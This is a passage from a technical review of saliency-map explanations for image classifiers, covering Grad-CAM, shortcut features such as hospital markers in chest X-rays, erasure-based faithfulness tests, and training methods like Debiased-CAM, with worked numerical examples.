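# Training classifiers for faithful saliency explanations when inputs contain spurious biases

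## Saliency maps, spurious features and what "faithful" means

A saliency map scores each part of an image by how much it mattered to one prediction of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Displayed as a heatmap over the image, the map helps a person check whether the classifier relied on the right evidence. Some researchers also use the maps during training, hoping to get classifiers whose maps people can trust or classifiers that rely on better evidence. These are different goals, but the literature often conflates them.

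In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) gave a standard image network a photograph of a man holding a fish. The network classified it as "Fish", and the saliency map centred on the fish. When they blurred the photograph moderately, the label was still "Fish", but the map highlighted the man or the background instead. Under heavy blur, the label changed to "Dog". Retraining the network on blurred photographs did not bring the map back to the fish. Someone reading such a map could easily conclude that a correct label was wrong.

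The second map may be accurate. Photos of caught fish often show someone holding them, so the network may really have used the man. If it did, the network needs fixing rather than the map.

### How a map comes out of a classifier

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defines a probabilistic classifier as a function that gives each pair of input and label a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers for each input adding up to 1. Training adjusts the function's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how bad its predictions are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The loss does not depend on which part of the image the network used, so a network that predicts "Fish" from the fish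 has the same loss as one that predicts it from the man's hands with the same probability.

The oldest kind of saliency map in wide use is the input gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. A bright pixel is one where a small change would raise or lower the score a lot.

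An input gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) note in *Right for the Right Reasons* that these gradients can be uninformatively small for inputs far from the decision boundary, where the classifier's confidence is already high. Potyka and colleagues give a case in which no single score could be right. Their classifier has one feature, x, and its probability for the positive class is the logistic function of x². As x increases, the probability falls from 0.56 at x = −0.5 to 0.50 at x = 0, then rises to 0.73 at x = 1. A score for x can therefore describe the classifier only in some neighbourhood of the input, and that neighbourhood shrinks as x approaches zero.

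Most of the training methods for images use a different map, Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built for convolutional networks. Such a network passes the image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces an activation map, a coarse grid with high values where the filter has found its pattern. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps of the last convolutional layer and gives each a weight:

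αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score of the class in question, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of filter k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight αₖ is thus the average gradient of the class score over the filter's whole map. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values set to zero:

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting Grad-CAM map is blurry by construction. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) applies Grad-CAM to a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, and gets a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell represents a square 32 pixels wide.

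A toy case with two filters and a four-cell grid illustrates the last step. The first filter has a weight of 0.5 and fires only in the top-left cell. The second has a weight of −0.2 and fires only in the bottom-right cell.

| Cell | First activation map | Second activation map | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
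| Bottom right | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

The bottom right corner counted against the class, but the finished map shows nothing there. Suppose the network computes its class score by averaging each activation map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. Then, leaving aside any constant term, the cells of the weighted sum add up to the score exactly, so the score is 1. The displayed map adds up to 2, and a reader can't tell from it that negative evidence cancelled half of that total.

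Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to drop negative values because they wanted the regions that support a class and expected negative regions to belong to other objects in the picture. They also found that the maps located objects less well without it. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the step as a heuristic but defends applying it at the end of the calculation. Reversing the sign of the gradients recovers the discarded regions, and Selvaraju and colleagues propose the result as a "counterfactual" map. For the toy grid, this map has a 1 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere.

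The averaging step also loses information. Suppose one filter's gradients in the four cells are 3, −1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so Grad-CAM counts any activation in the second cell as support for the class, even though more activation there would lower the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) makes the general objection that Grad-CAM can highlight locations that do not raise the class score.

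### Two problems that share the name "bias"

Zhang and colleagues use "bias" as engineers do when describing measurements, to mean an error that pushes in one direction, as opposed to random noise. Their examples are blur, a shifted colour temperature, and the change from day to night. They explicitly exclude social bias. A bias in this sense alters the whole image and need not be related to the label. For example, photographs of fish are no more likely to be blurred than photographs of churches.

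A shortcut is a different thing. It is a feature that predicts the label in the training data and has nothing to do with the intended task. The best-known case comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH) the figure was 1.2%. With a gap that wide, a rule that ignores the lungs and asks only which hospital took the picture does well. It reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

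A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new pooled images from them and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two training hospitals taken separately, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the stronger shortcut raised the first score to 0.899 and lowered the second to 0.641.

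Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Covering that corner would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

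The two kinds of bias can overlap. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than its wards did, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The reversal changed the whole image, like a colour shift, but it also correlated with the label, because pneumonia was less common in the emergency department (32.8%) than on the wards (41.1%). A classifier can use any corruption that correlates with the label as a shortcut.

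The distinction still matters for choosing a repair, because each family of training methods was developed for a particular problem. Debiased-CAM, by Zhang and colleagues, targets systematic corruption. It trains a second network to produce, for a blurred image, the map that a first network gave for the sharp one. Zhang and colleagues assume that the map for the sharp image is worth copying. If the first network relied on a hospital token, its map for a sharp X-ray would show the token, and the second network would learn to show it too. Methods that use a rationale mask, which marks the pixels that should or should not count, target shortcuts. Ross and colleagues use such masks to penalise reliance on the marked pixels. A third group of methods uses neither clean copies nor masks. These methods hide or erase pixels that seem not to matter, or train the network to give the same map when the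 image is flipped or cropped. They are mostly meant to fix maps that are noisy or unstable on ordinary images, and may or may not also help with shortcuts.

### Three standards for a good map

If the X-ray network diagnosed pneumonia entirely from a marker in the corner, what should its saliency map look like?

If the map is supposed to show what the prediction depends on, it should highlight the marker. This property is called model faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Potyka and colleagues define two kinds of faithfulness more precisely. A score is qualitatively faithful if its sign matches the direction in which the feature moves the output, and quantitatively faithful if its size matches the size of the effect. They also define a stronger version,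 which requires a feature with a score of zero to have no effect. Grad-CAM fails an analogous test in the toy grid above, where a cell that lowered the class score received a zero.

A saliency map is plausible if it matches what a person would mark, which here is the lungs. For the network in question, a map of the lungs would be plausible but false. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this combination may be the worst. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction about reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also warn against asking people to grade faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so their grades measure plausibility. Comparing a map with human labels also measures plausibility. Tests of faithfulness instead alter the input and record what happens to the output.

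The third standard is the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the second network's map for a corrupted image and the original network's map for the clean version. Zhang and colleagues call this "CAM Faithfulness", but clean-map agreement is a better name, because it doesn't measure what the second network's prediction depends on. The map of the man holding the fish was bad by this standard but may have been fine by the standard of model faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that the deviated maps of their baseline networks "truly reflect the model reasoning". For the X-ray network, clean-map agreement would be high for a map of the marker if the reference network used the marker, and for a map of the lungs if it used the lungs.

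Selvaraju and colleagues thought there was a natural trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, since a complete description of a deep network would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, tested several explanation methods on text classifiers and found that Shapley values and LIME did comparatively well on both. They used the language model GPT-4 in place of a human expert, which is a weakness, and agreement over the full ranking of words was poor even where the top few matched. Still, their result is unsurprising, because one map can satisfy both standards when a model relies on the features that people rely on. The conflict arises when the model uses a shortcut, and those are the cases where people need the map.

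Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions from each, at NIH and at hospitals in California and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. At NIH, this measure did not distinguish the convolutional network's correct alarms from its false ones (an AUC of 0.484, where 0.5 is chance). In Hanoi it helped somewhat (0.618). Adding it to the network's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011 at any site. Some shortcuts also lie where a radiologist would look anyway. For example, collapsed lungs are often treated with a chest drain, which appears on the X-ray but is not part of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an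 earlier finding that a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was visible and 0.770 when it was not. On a 7 by 7 grid, the drain and the diseased lung can share a cell.

A network does not necessarily use what one of its parts responds to. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component of an image network that concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals print text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. It still did so in 121 of those 123 after the whole network was retrained on X-rays. Yet when they disabled the component in a working diagnostic network, predictions changed no more often on the affected images (4.9%) than on the others (5.2%). The same was true when they also disabled two more suspect components. They conclude that the network stores the signal redundantly, in places they had not found. That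 is possible, but they would have seen the same result if the diagnosis did not depend on the printed text.

### Two repairs and one training objective

There are, then, two things one might fix. One can change the map, or one can change what the model uses.

Selvaraju and colleagues changed what a model uses by changing its training data. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the size of each class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%.

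Changing the map alone can hide a model's reliance on spurious features without removing it. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that someone could retrain an unfair model's explanations until the model appeared fair. Most methods that train on saliency maps aim to correct the model as well, in the hope that pushing a network towards the right map will force it to use the right evidence.

The usual way to push is to add a term to the loss. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, write the general objective in a form equivalent to this:

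total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. The explanation loss measures how far the current saliency map is from what the designer wants, and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is too large, the prediction loss has little effect, and Ross and colleagues found that their classifier then did no better than guessing. They recommend raising λ until the two terms are roughly equal in size. They also advise against choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data that contains the same shortcut, because a model can score well on such data by using the shortcut.

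Methods differ mainly in their explanation loss. Ross and colleagues sum the squared input gradients over every pixel that a mask marks as irrelevant, so the loss falls as those gradients approach zero. They shrink gradients in the wrong places rather than enlarge them in the right places because nobody knows in advance how large a correct gradient should be. Debiased-CAM uses the mean squared difference between two Grad-CAM maps.

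In every version, the explanation loss depends on the network only through the map, so it cannot penalise anything the map leaves out. In the X-ray example, pneumonia was rare at the NIH, so an NIH token is evidence against pneumonia. If a network used the token this way, its Grad-CAM map for "pneumonia" would have a negative value in the token's corner. The ReLU would set that value to zero, and a penalty on highlighting the corner would then be zero too. Dembinsky and colleagues report a broadly similar gap between maps and behaviour. In their tests, losses that act on the map mostly made maps more plausible, while training on images with the background removed did more to change what the network relied on.

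Training a network to produce better saliency maps also takes more computation. A gradient-based map is already a first derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels or activations. To improve the map, the training procedure must differentiate it again with respect to the network's weights, which gives a second derivative. For a one-pixel model with score w²x, the input gradient is w², and training needs its derivative with respect to w, which is 2w. Ross and colleagues trace penalties on input gradients back to Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun, who in 1992 called their procedure "double backpropagation" and used it to help networks generalise, not to explain them.

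## Measuring whether a saliency map is faithful

Most tests of faithfulness erase part of the image and record how the prediction changes. But the prediction may change because of the erasing itself as well as the loss of evidence.

### Erasing pixels in order of score

The most common tests, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (2018). Deletion removes pixels from most to least salient and tracks the probability of the class that the map explains. If the most salient pixels are the ones the classifier relies on, the probability drops early. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise early and a higher score is better.

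Suppose an image has four equal patches and the network gives "Fish" a probability of 0.9. Removing the patches in the order given by one map lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the area under the probability curve is 0.25. Removing them in another map's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an area of 0.55. The first map is better by this test. The test doesn't require anyone to mark where the fish is, which *RISE* describes as an advantage.

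Deletion assumes that removing a pixel removes only its evidence. It also works poorly when either of two features is enough for the label. For example, if these features are the fish and the man holding it, erasing the fish alone barely changes the probability, so a map that ranks the fish first gets a poor score.

Insertion and deletion can also rank the same maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts close to the original image, whereas insertion starts with a black image, far from the network's usual inputs. In the paper's tests of its own method, a finer map improved the deletion score but worsened the insertion score. The result of comparing a coarse Grad-CAM map with a pixel-level gradient map may therefore depend partly on which test the researcher chose.

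The Decaying Degradation Score, which Dembinsky and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Šimić, Sabol and Veas, runs the erasure twice. One run removes the most relevant pixels first and the other removes the least relevant first. After each step, the test asks only whether the network still predicts its original class:

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Here n is the number of steps. Lᵢ is 1 if the original prediction is unchanged after step i of the least-relevant-first run and 0 otherwise, and Mᵢ is defined the same way for the most-relevant-first run. The cubed factor gives early steps most of the weight.

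Suppose an image has three patches, A, B and C, and the prediction depends on A alone. A map that ranks them A, B, C gives the following result.

| Step | Weight | L (erase C, B, A) | M (erase A, B, C) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8/27 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 1.30. If the map had ranked A second, both runs would have lost the prediction at step 2 and the score would be 0. If it had ranked A last, the score would be −1.30. The formula has no normalising constant, so the best possible score grows with the number of steps. The best possible score is about 5.5 with the 20 steps of 5% each that Dembinsky and colleagues use for pixel maps.

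Both runs erase the same number of pixels at each step, so some of the network's reaction to erased images should cancel out. The cancellation may be incomplete, because a solid hole in the middle of an image may affect a network differently from scattered holes around the edge. The score also doesn't count any loss of confidence that leaves the predicted label unchanged.

A saliency map can score well on any of these tests even if the classifier is bad. For example, if an X-ray network relies on the metal token, a map that highlights the token should score well.

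### Lost evidence or strange images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are erased is due to the altered images being unlike the training images. They started with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived the erasure, but the original network could not use it because it had never seen such images.

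To address this, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network on the altered training images. If the new network does badly on the altered test images, the map had given high scores to informative pixels. They repeated the training five times for each setting and compared every map with a random ranking of pixels.

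Plain input gradients and two related methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than the random ranking, and often did worse. Without retraining, the same maps had appeared to work. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread thinly over the image. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so ROAR may rate a map more highly for removing large connected areas.

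A more basic objection is that the retrained network is a different network. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, argue that it can reach the same accuracy using other features. Suppose a network trained on the chest X-rays from the previous section identified the hospital from the metal token. A faithful map would mark the token, and ROAR would erase it. A new network could identify the hospital from dozens of other regions, so its accuracy would hardly fall and the faithful map would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until a whole set of redundant features is gone, and they erase different fractions of the image hoping to see a sudden fall at that point. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) raises a related objection, that removing individual pixels often fails to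 remove the feature they belong to.

Hooker and colleagues' toy example also illustrates the problem, although they offer it as evidence for retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and added strong noise shared across all 16. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features. With retraining, it held steady until 75% of the features were gone, which correctly shows that the ranking is bad if the goal is to find information about the label. But a least-squares model, the kind they used, generally puts weight on the uninformative features too, because they help it subtract the shared noise, so the original model did depend on them. ROAR measures which features carry information about the label, but checking a particular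 classifier for shortcuts requires knowing which features that classifier uses.

Ismail and colleagues compared three ways of replacing the most salient pixels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background: with black, with the mean pixel value, and with the mean value followed by retraining. Their paper is about a method that retrains a network while masking the pixels with the smallest gradients, but this comparison used an ordinarily trained network. They treat the curve for black pixels as the ground truth because the network had seen plenty of black background during training. Neither of the other two curves matched it. They conclude that erasure tests may be unreliable unless one knows what an uninformative pixel looks like, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

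Even black is not perfectly neutral, because blank pixels are evidence too. For example, a gap in the left side of an 8 makes it look like a 3. Painting a blank pixel black changes nothing, so the black curve can't measure the importance of those pixels. Still, painting pixels black avoids the grey patches that no digit in the training data contains.

Another way to keep images familiar is to change them less. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) replaces erasure with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to alter a network's output. It reports that, of the metrics it tried, only this one passed all of its sanity checks, which tested whether metrics scored simple baseline maps sensibly. But small changes may show only what the network is sensitive to for images very similar to this one, while a person who sees the fish highlighted probably wants to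 know what would happen without the fish.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build both concerns into a definition. They call an explanation faithful only with respect to a particular model, a set of permitted interventions and a tolerance ξ. It must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict what each intervention does to the output, to within ξ.
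- **Validity.** The model was trained on the altered inputs that the interventions produce, or explicitly regularised for them.

For example, suppose the class score is 5 and the map gives a corner a score of 2. The map predicts a class score of 3 once the corner is masked. If the actual score is 2.9, the error is 0.1, which meets the agreement condition at ξ = 0.5. The map still fails the validity condition if the network was not trained on images with masked corners. Madsen and colleagues criticize gradient maps on agreement, because the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of a large one. They criticize perturbation methods on validity.

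This definition comes from work on language models, where training can include masked words from the start. An ordinary image classifier does not meet the second condition, so its deletion score is hard to interpret under this definition. Training on masked images would help, and unlike in ROAR, the network tested would be the one being explained. But it complicates comparisons with ordinary training, because the network's confidence in its original prediction may fall more slowly as pixels are removed, which changes its deletion score even if its map is no more accurate.

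### Comparing a map with a mask

Many papers also report how well a map matches a rationale mask, usually an outline of the object. The simplest measure is attribution mass, the share of the total saliency that falls inside the mask:

mass = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels inside the mask / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. A map with three quarters of its saliency on the fish has a mass of 0.75. The measure depends on the size of the mask. If the fish fills 40% of the picture, a completely uniform map gets 0.40.

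Intersection over union (IoU) compares shapes instead. It takes the pixels above a threshold and divides the area they share with the mask by the total area the two cover. If each region has four pixels and they share two, the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. The result depends on the threshold, so Dembinsky and colleagues compute IoU at 101 thresholds and take the area under the curve. They also report how often a random pixel inside the mask scores higher than a random pixel outside it.

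All of these measure plausibility when the mask shows what a person considers relevant. Their formulas use only the map and the mask, so replacing the classifier but keeping the old map would not change the score.

The same arithmetic does test faithfulness if the mask shows what the network actually uses. The difficulty is getting such a mask.

### Networks with a planted answer

One approach is to design a dataset in which only certain features predict the label, train a network on it, and treat those features as the ones a faithful map should highlight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that the network may not use all of those features. They trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. A map that ignored the centre would have been faithful to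 this network but would have been scored as wrong.

They therefore set a network's weights by hand. Its task is to name the most common of several target colours in an image. One part of the network detects each colour exactly. For a colour with given red, green and blue values, three small circuits each output 1 if their value matches, and the detector computes

ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2)

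This gives 1 when all three match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the detections. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore affects the output equally. The finished network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about the size of a small image classifier.

Zhang, Li and colleagues knew which pixels supported the class, so they could grade the maps directly. Grad-CAM found most of these pixels, although enlarging its coarse grid spread the map over neighbouring ones. Integrated gradients, which compares an image with a blank reference image, failed when the reference was black but succeeded when it was the true background colour, a grey only 20 steps from black on a scale of 255.

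To check the two tests, Zhang, Li and colleagues ranked the map-making methods by insertion and by deletion and compared each ranking with the true one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed at random into the count, to imitate how trained networks behave on strange inputs. The correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. The drop was larger for insertion, as one would expect if its early images are the strangest. The size of the drop depends on how the extra channels were wired, so it can't be carried over to real classifiers. The 0.61 may be more worrying, because deletion ranked the methods only moderately well even without the extra channels.

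Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, go back to trained networks but check what they learned. Their networks answer questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In one dataset, the grids also contain red squares that are not to the left of the circle, so a network has to use the positions. In the other, every red square is to the left of the circle, so counting all the red squares gives the correct answer. They trained the same architecture on each dataset. The network trained on the second answered every question there correctly but got only 49% on the first. It still scored 100% on questions without a spatial relation, so it failed because it ignored positions, as intended.

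Explanations of the network that used a shortcut should differ from those of the network that used positions. Belsare and colleagues tested several methods that explain decisions about images and text together, and the methods did not separate the two networks in the expected way. With MultiViz, the attribution mass on the relevant shapes was about 0.44 for both. With MultiSHAP, it was higher for the shortcut network (0.689) than for the network that used positions (0.616).

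Some of this similarity is legitimate. On images without misplaced red squares, both networks have to use the same squares, and a faithful map for the shortcut network would differ mainly by leaving out the blue circle. Attribution mass measures that difference only crudely. MultiSHAP also highlighted misplaced red squares for the network that had learned to exclude them, which is stronger evidence that its maps are unfaithful. But a network has to detect a square to exclude it, so even this evidence is less clear-cut than Belsare and colleagues suggest.

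### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for, but a hospital that buys a classifier usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps help in that situation. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each training set an artificial shortcut: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

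They tested whether a network relied on a shortcut by adding it to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the shortcut. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

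When the tag was in the image, the maps of spurious networks pointed to it, but so did the maps of normal networks. The table gives the similarity between input-gradient maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For the dogs, the map from the network that ignored the tag matched the ideal map better than the map from the network that relied on it. Large blank areas may explain some of the similarity, but they would do so for both networks. A person looking at such a map would have little basis for saying which network was defective. With the blurred background, the network's reliance was hard to see with any of the map methods, even when the researchers knew about it.

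A person who has only images without the tag is worse off, because a faithful map can't highlight something that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. Their results are less decisive than that, because the input-gradient maps did differ. Their similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by the paper's own scale. But someone with only one network would have no normal network to compare it with, and would not know what the difference meant.

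Their study with 200 participants is closer to practice. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a spurious network was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with saliency maps. A normal network with maps had a median rating of 4. The maps made people more hesitant to recommend the spurious network but did not lead them to reject it. A warning did not lower the rating with maps any further. The median was 2 only among people who had both a warning and a different tool, which measures a network's sensitivity to named concepts.

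*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common score for how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts. It is more hopeful, arguing that some of them may be effective. But a person reading one map may not see the information that a statistical comparison can extract from explanations.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares saliency maps from three networks instead of relying on a person to read them. The first network is the classifier being audited, the second was trained for the same task on balanced data, and the third predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR makes maps for all three on the same test images, divides the images into regions, and ranks the regions by average saliency. A network's profile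 is the median rank of each region across all images. OSCAR then removes whatever the balanced network's profile can account for from the other two profiles and correlates what remains. A high correlation means that the audited classifier's saliency is shifted, relative to the balanced network's, toward the regions that reveal the attribute.

Achara and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men, and on chest X-rays and brain scans with similar imbalances between disease and sex. With a ResNet-50, the correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 and fell as the training data became more balanced. But a simple classifier could predict gender almost equally well from the internal features of a face network trained on skewed data (an AUC of 0.982) or balanced data (0.972). OSCAR therefore tracked something closer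 to how much a network uses an attribute than to whether its features contain that attribute.

OSCAR can find a cue that people can't see, such as whatever reveals a patient's sex in a brain scan, but only if someone has labeled the relevant attribute. It also relies on the maps being faithful, and the images must line up roughly so that a region means the same thing in each. Anyone with the necessary labels can also detect a shortcut without a map by comparing accuracy across groups, as Achara and colleagues did to confirm that their skewed networks were using one. OSCAR also identifies where in the image the shortcut is. Achara and colleagues used these locations to dampen the implicated regions at test time, which improved accuracy for the worst-served group.

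## Training on the saliency maps of clean images (Debiased-CAM)

When someone deliberately blurs a photograph, the sharp original still exists, and a network trained on sharp photographs can produce a saliency map for it. Debiased-CAM uses that map as a training target, so nobody has to mark the object by hand.

Zhang and colleagues train the system in three steps:

1. They apply a known corruption, such as blur, to each clean training image and keep the label.
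2. They train a reference network on the clean images and compute its Grad-CAM maps.
3. They train a second network on the corrupted images, with the labels and the reference maps as targets.

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student usually copies the teacher's output probabilities. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) had already used a teacher's saliency maps as targets and reported that they improved distillation. Debiased-CAM instead gives the student a degraded version of the teacher's image. The student also learns its labels from the dataset and takes only the saliency maps from the teacher.

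Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim give the training details in a preprint of the same work, *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022). For blurred photographs of objects, they retrained only the last two blocks of layers in Inception v3, a standard network already trained on ImageNet.

### Making the map an output of the network

An ordinary classifier outputs class probabilities, and a separate program computes the Grad-CAM map afterwards. Zhang and colleagues instead build the Grad-CAM formula into the network as three extra layers. These compute the gradients of the chosen class's probability, the averages of those gradients, and the map itself.

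None of these layers has adjustable weights. Error signals pass through them to the layers that do, so training can change the map only by changing the activations or how the class probability depends on them. *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the map therefore still explains the network that makes the prediction. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that instead uses an additional network, an autoencoder, to imitate the teacher's explanations. Such a network could produce a map that highlights a fish even if the classifier relied on the man holding it.

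Fixed layers don't rule out a subtler version of the same problem. A cell in the last convolutional layer draws on a much larger area of the image than the square it covers in the displayed map. In a heavily blurred photograph, a student might use the man's arms to locate the fish and carry that information to the fish's cell. The student's map would match the target, although the evidence came from the man. Zhang and colleagues argue that their students could recover the clean maps because corrupted images retain enough useful information. That is probably right, but some of that information may be in the surroundings.

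The map layers also need a class to explain, since one photograph has different maps for "Fish" and "Dog". The network therefore takes a second input, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen class. Multiplying the predicted probabilities by this list leaves only that class's probability to differentiate. During training, the chosen class is the image's true class. After training, the user chooses the class, since the true one may be unknown. The second input goes only to the map layers, so the classifier can't use it to make its prediction.

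Training therefore supplies a target only for the true class, so the method does not directly train the map a user would check to understand a mistake. For example, if the network calls a blurred fish a dog, the user might ask for the "Dog" map to see why. The network has learned to reproduce "Dog" maps for photographs of dogs, but it never had a target for the "Dog" map of a fish.

### The loss, and why fine-tuning leaves the map free

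The full loss has three terms:

total loss = classification loss + λ × map loss + μ × level loss

The classification loss is cross-entropy. The map loss is the mean squared difference between the student's map and the reference map. The level loss is the squared difference between the actual strength of the corruption and the student's estimate. The weights λ and μ, which Zhang and colleagues write as ω with subscripts, are set before training.

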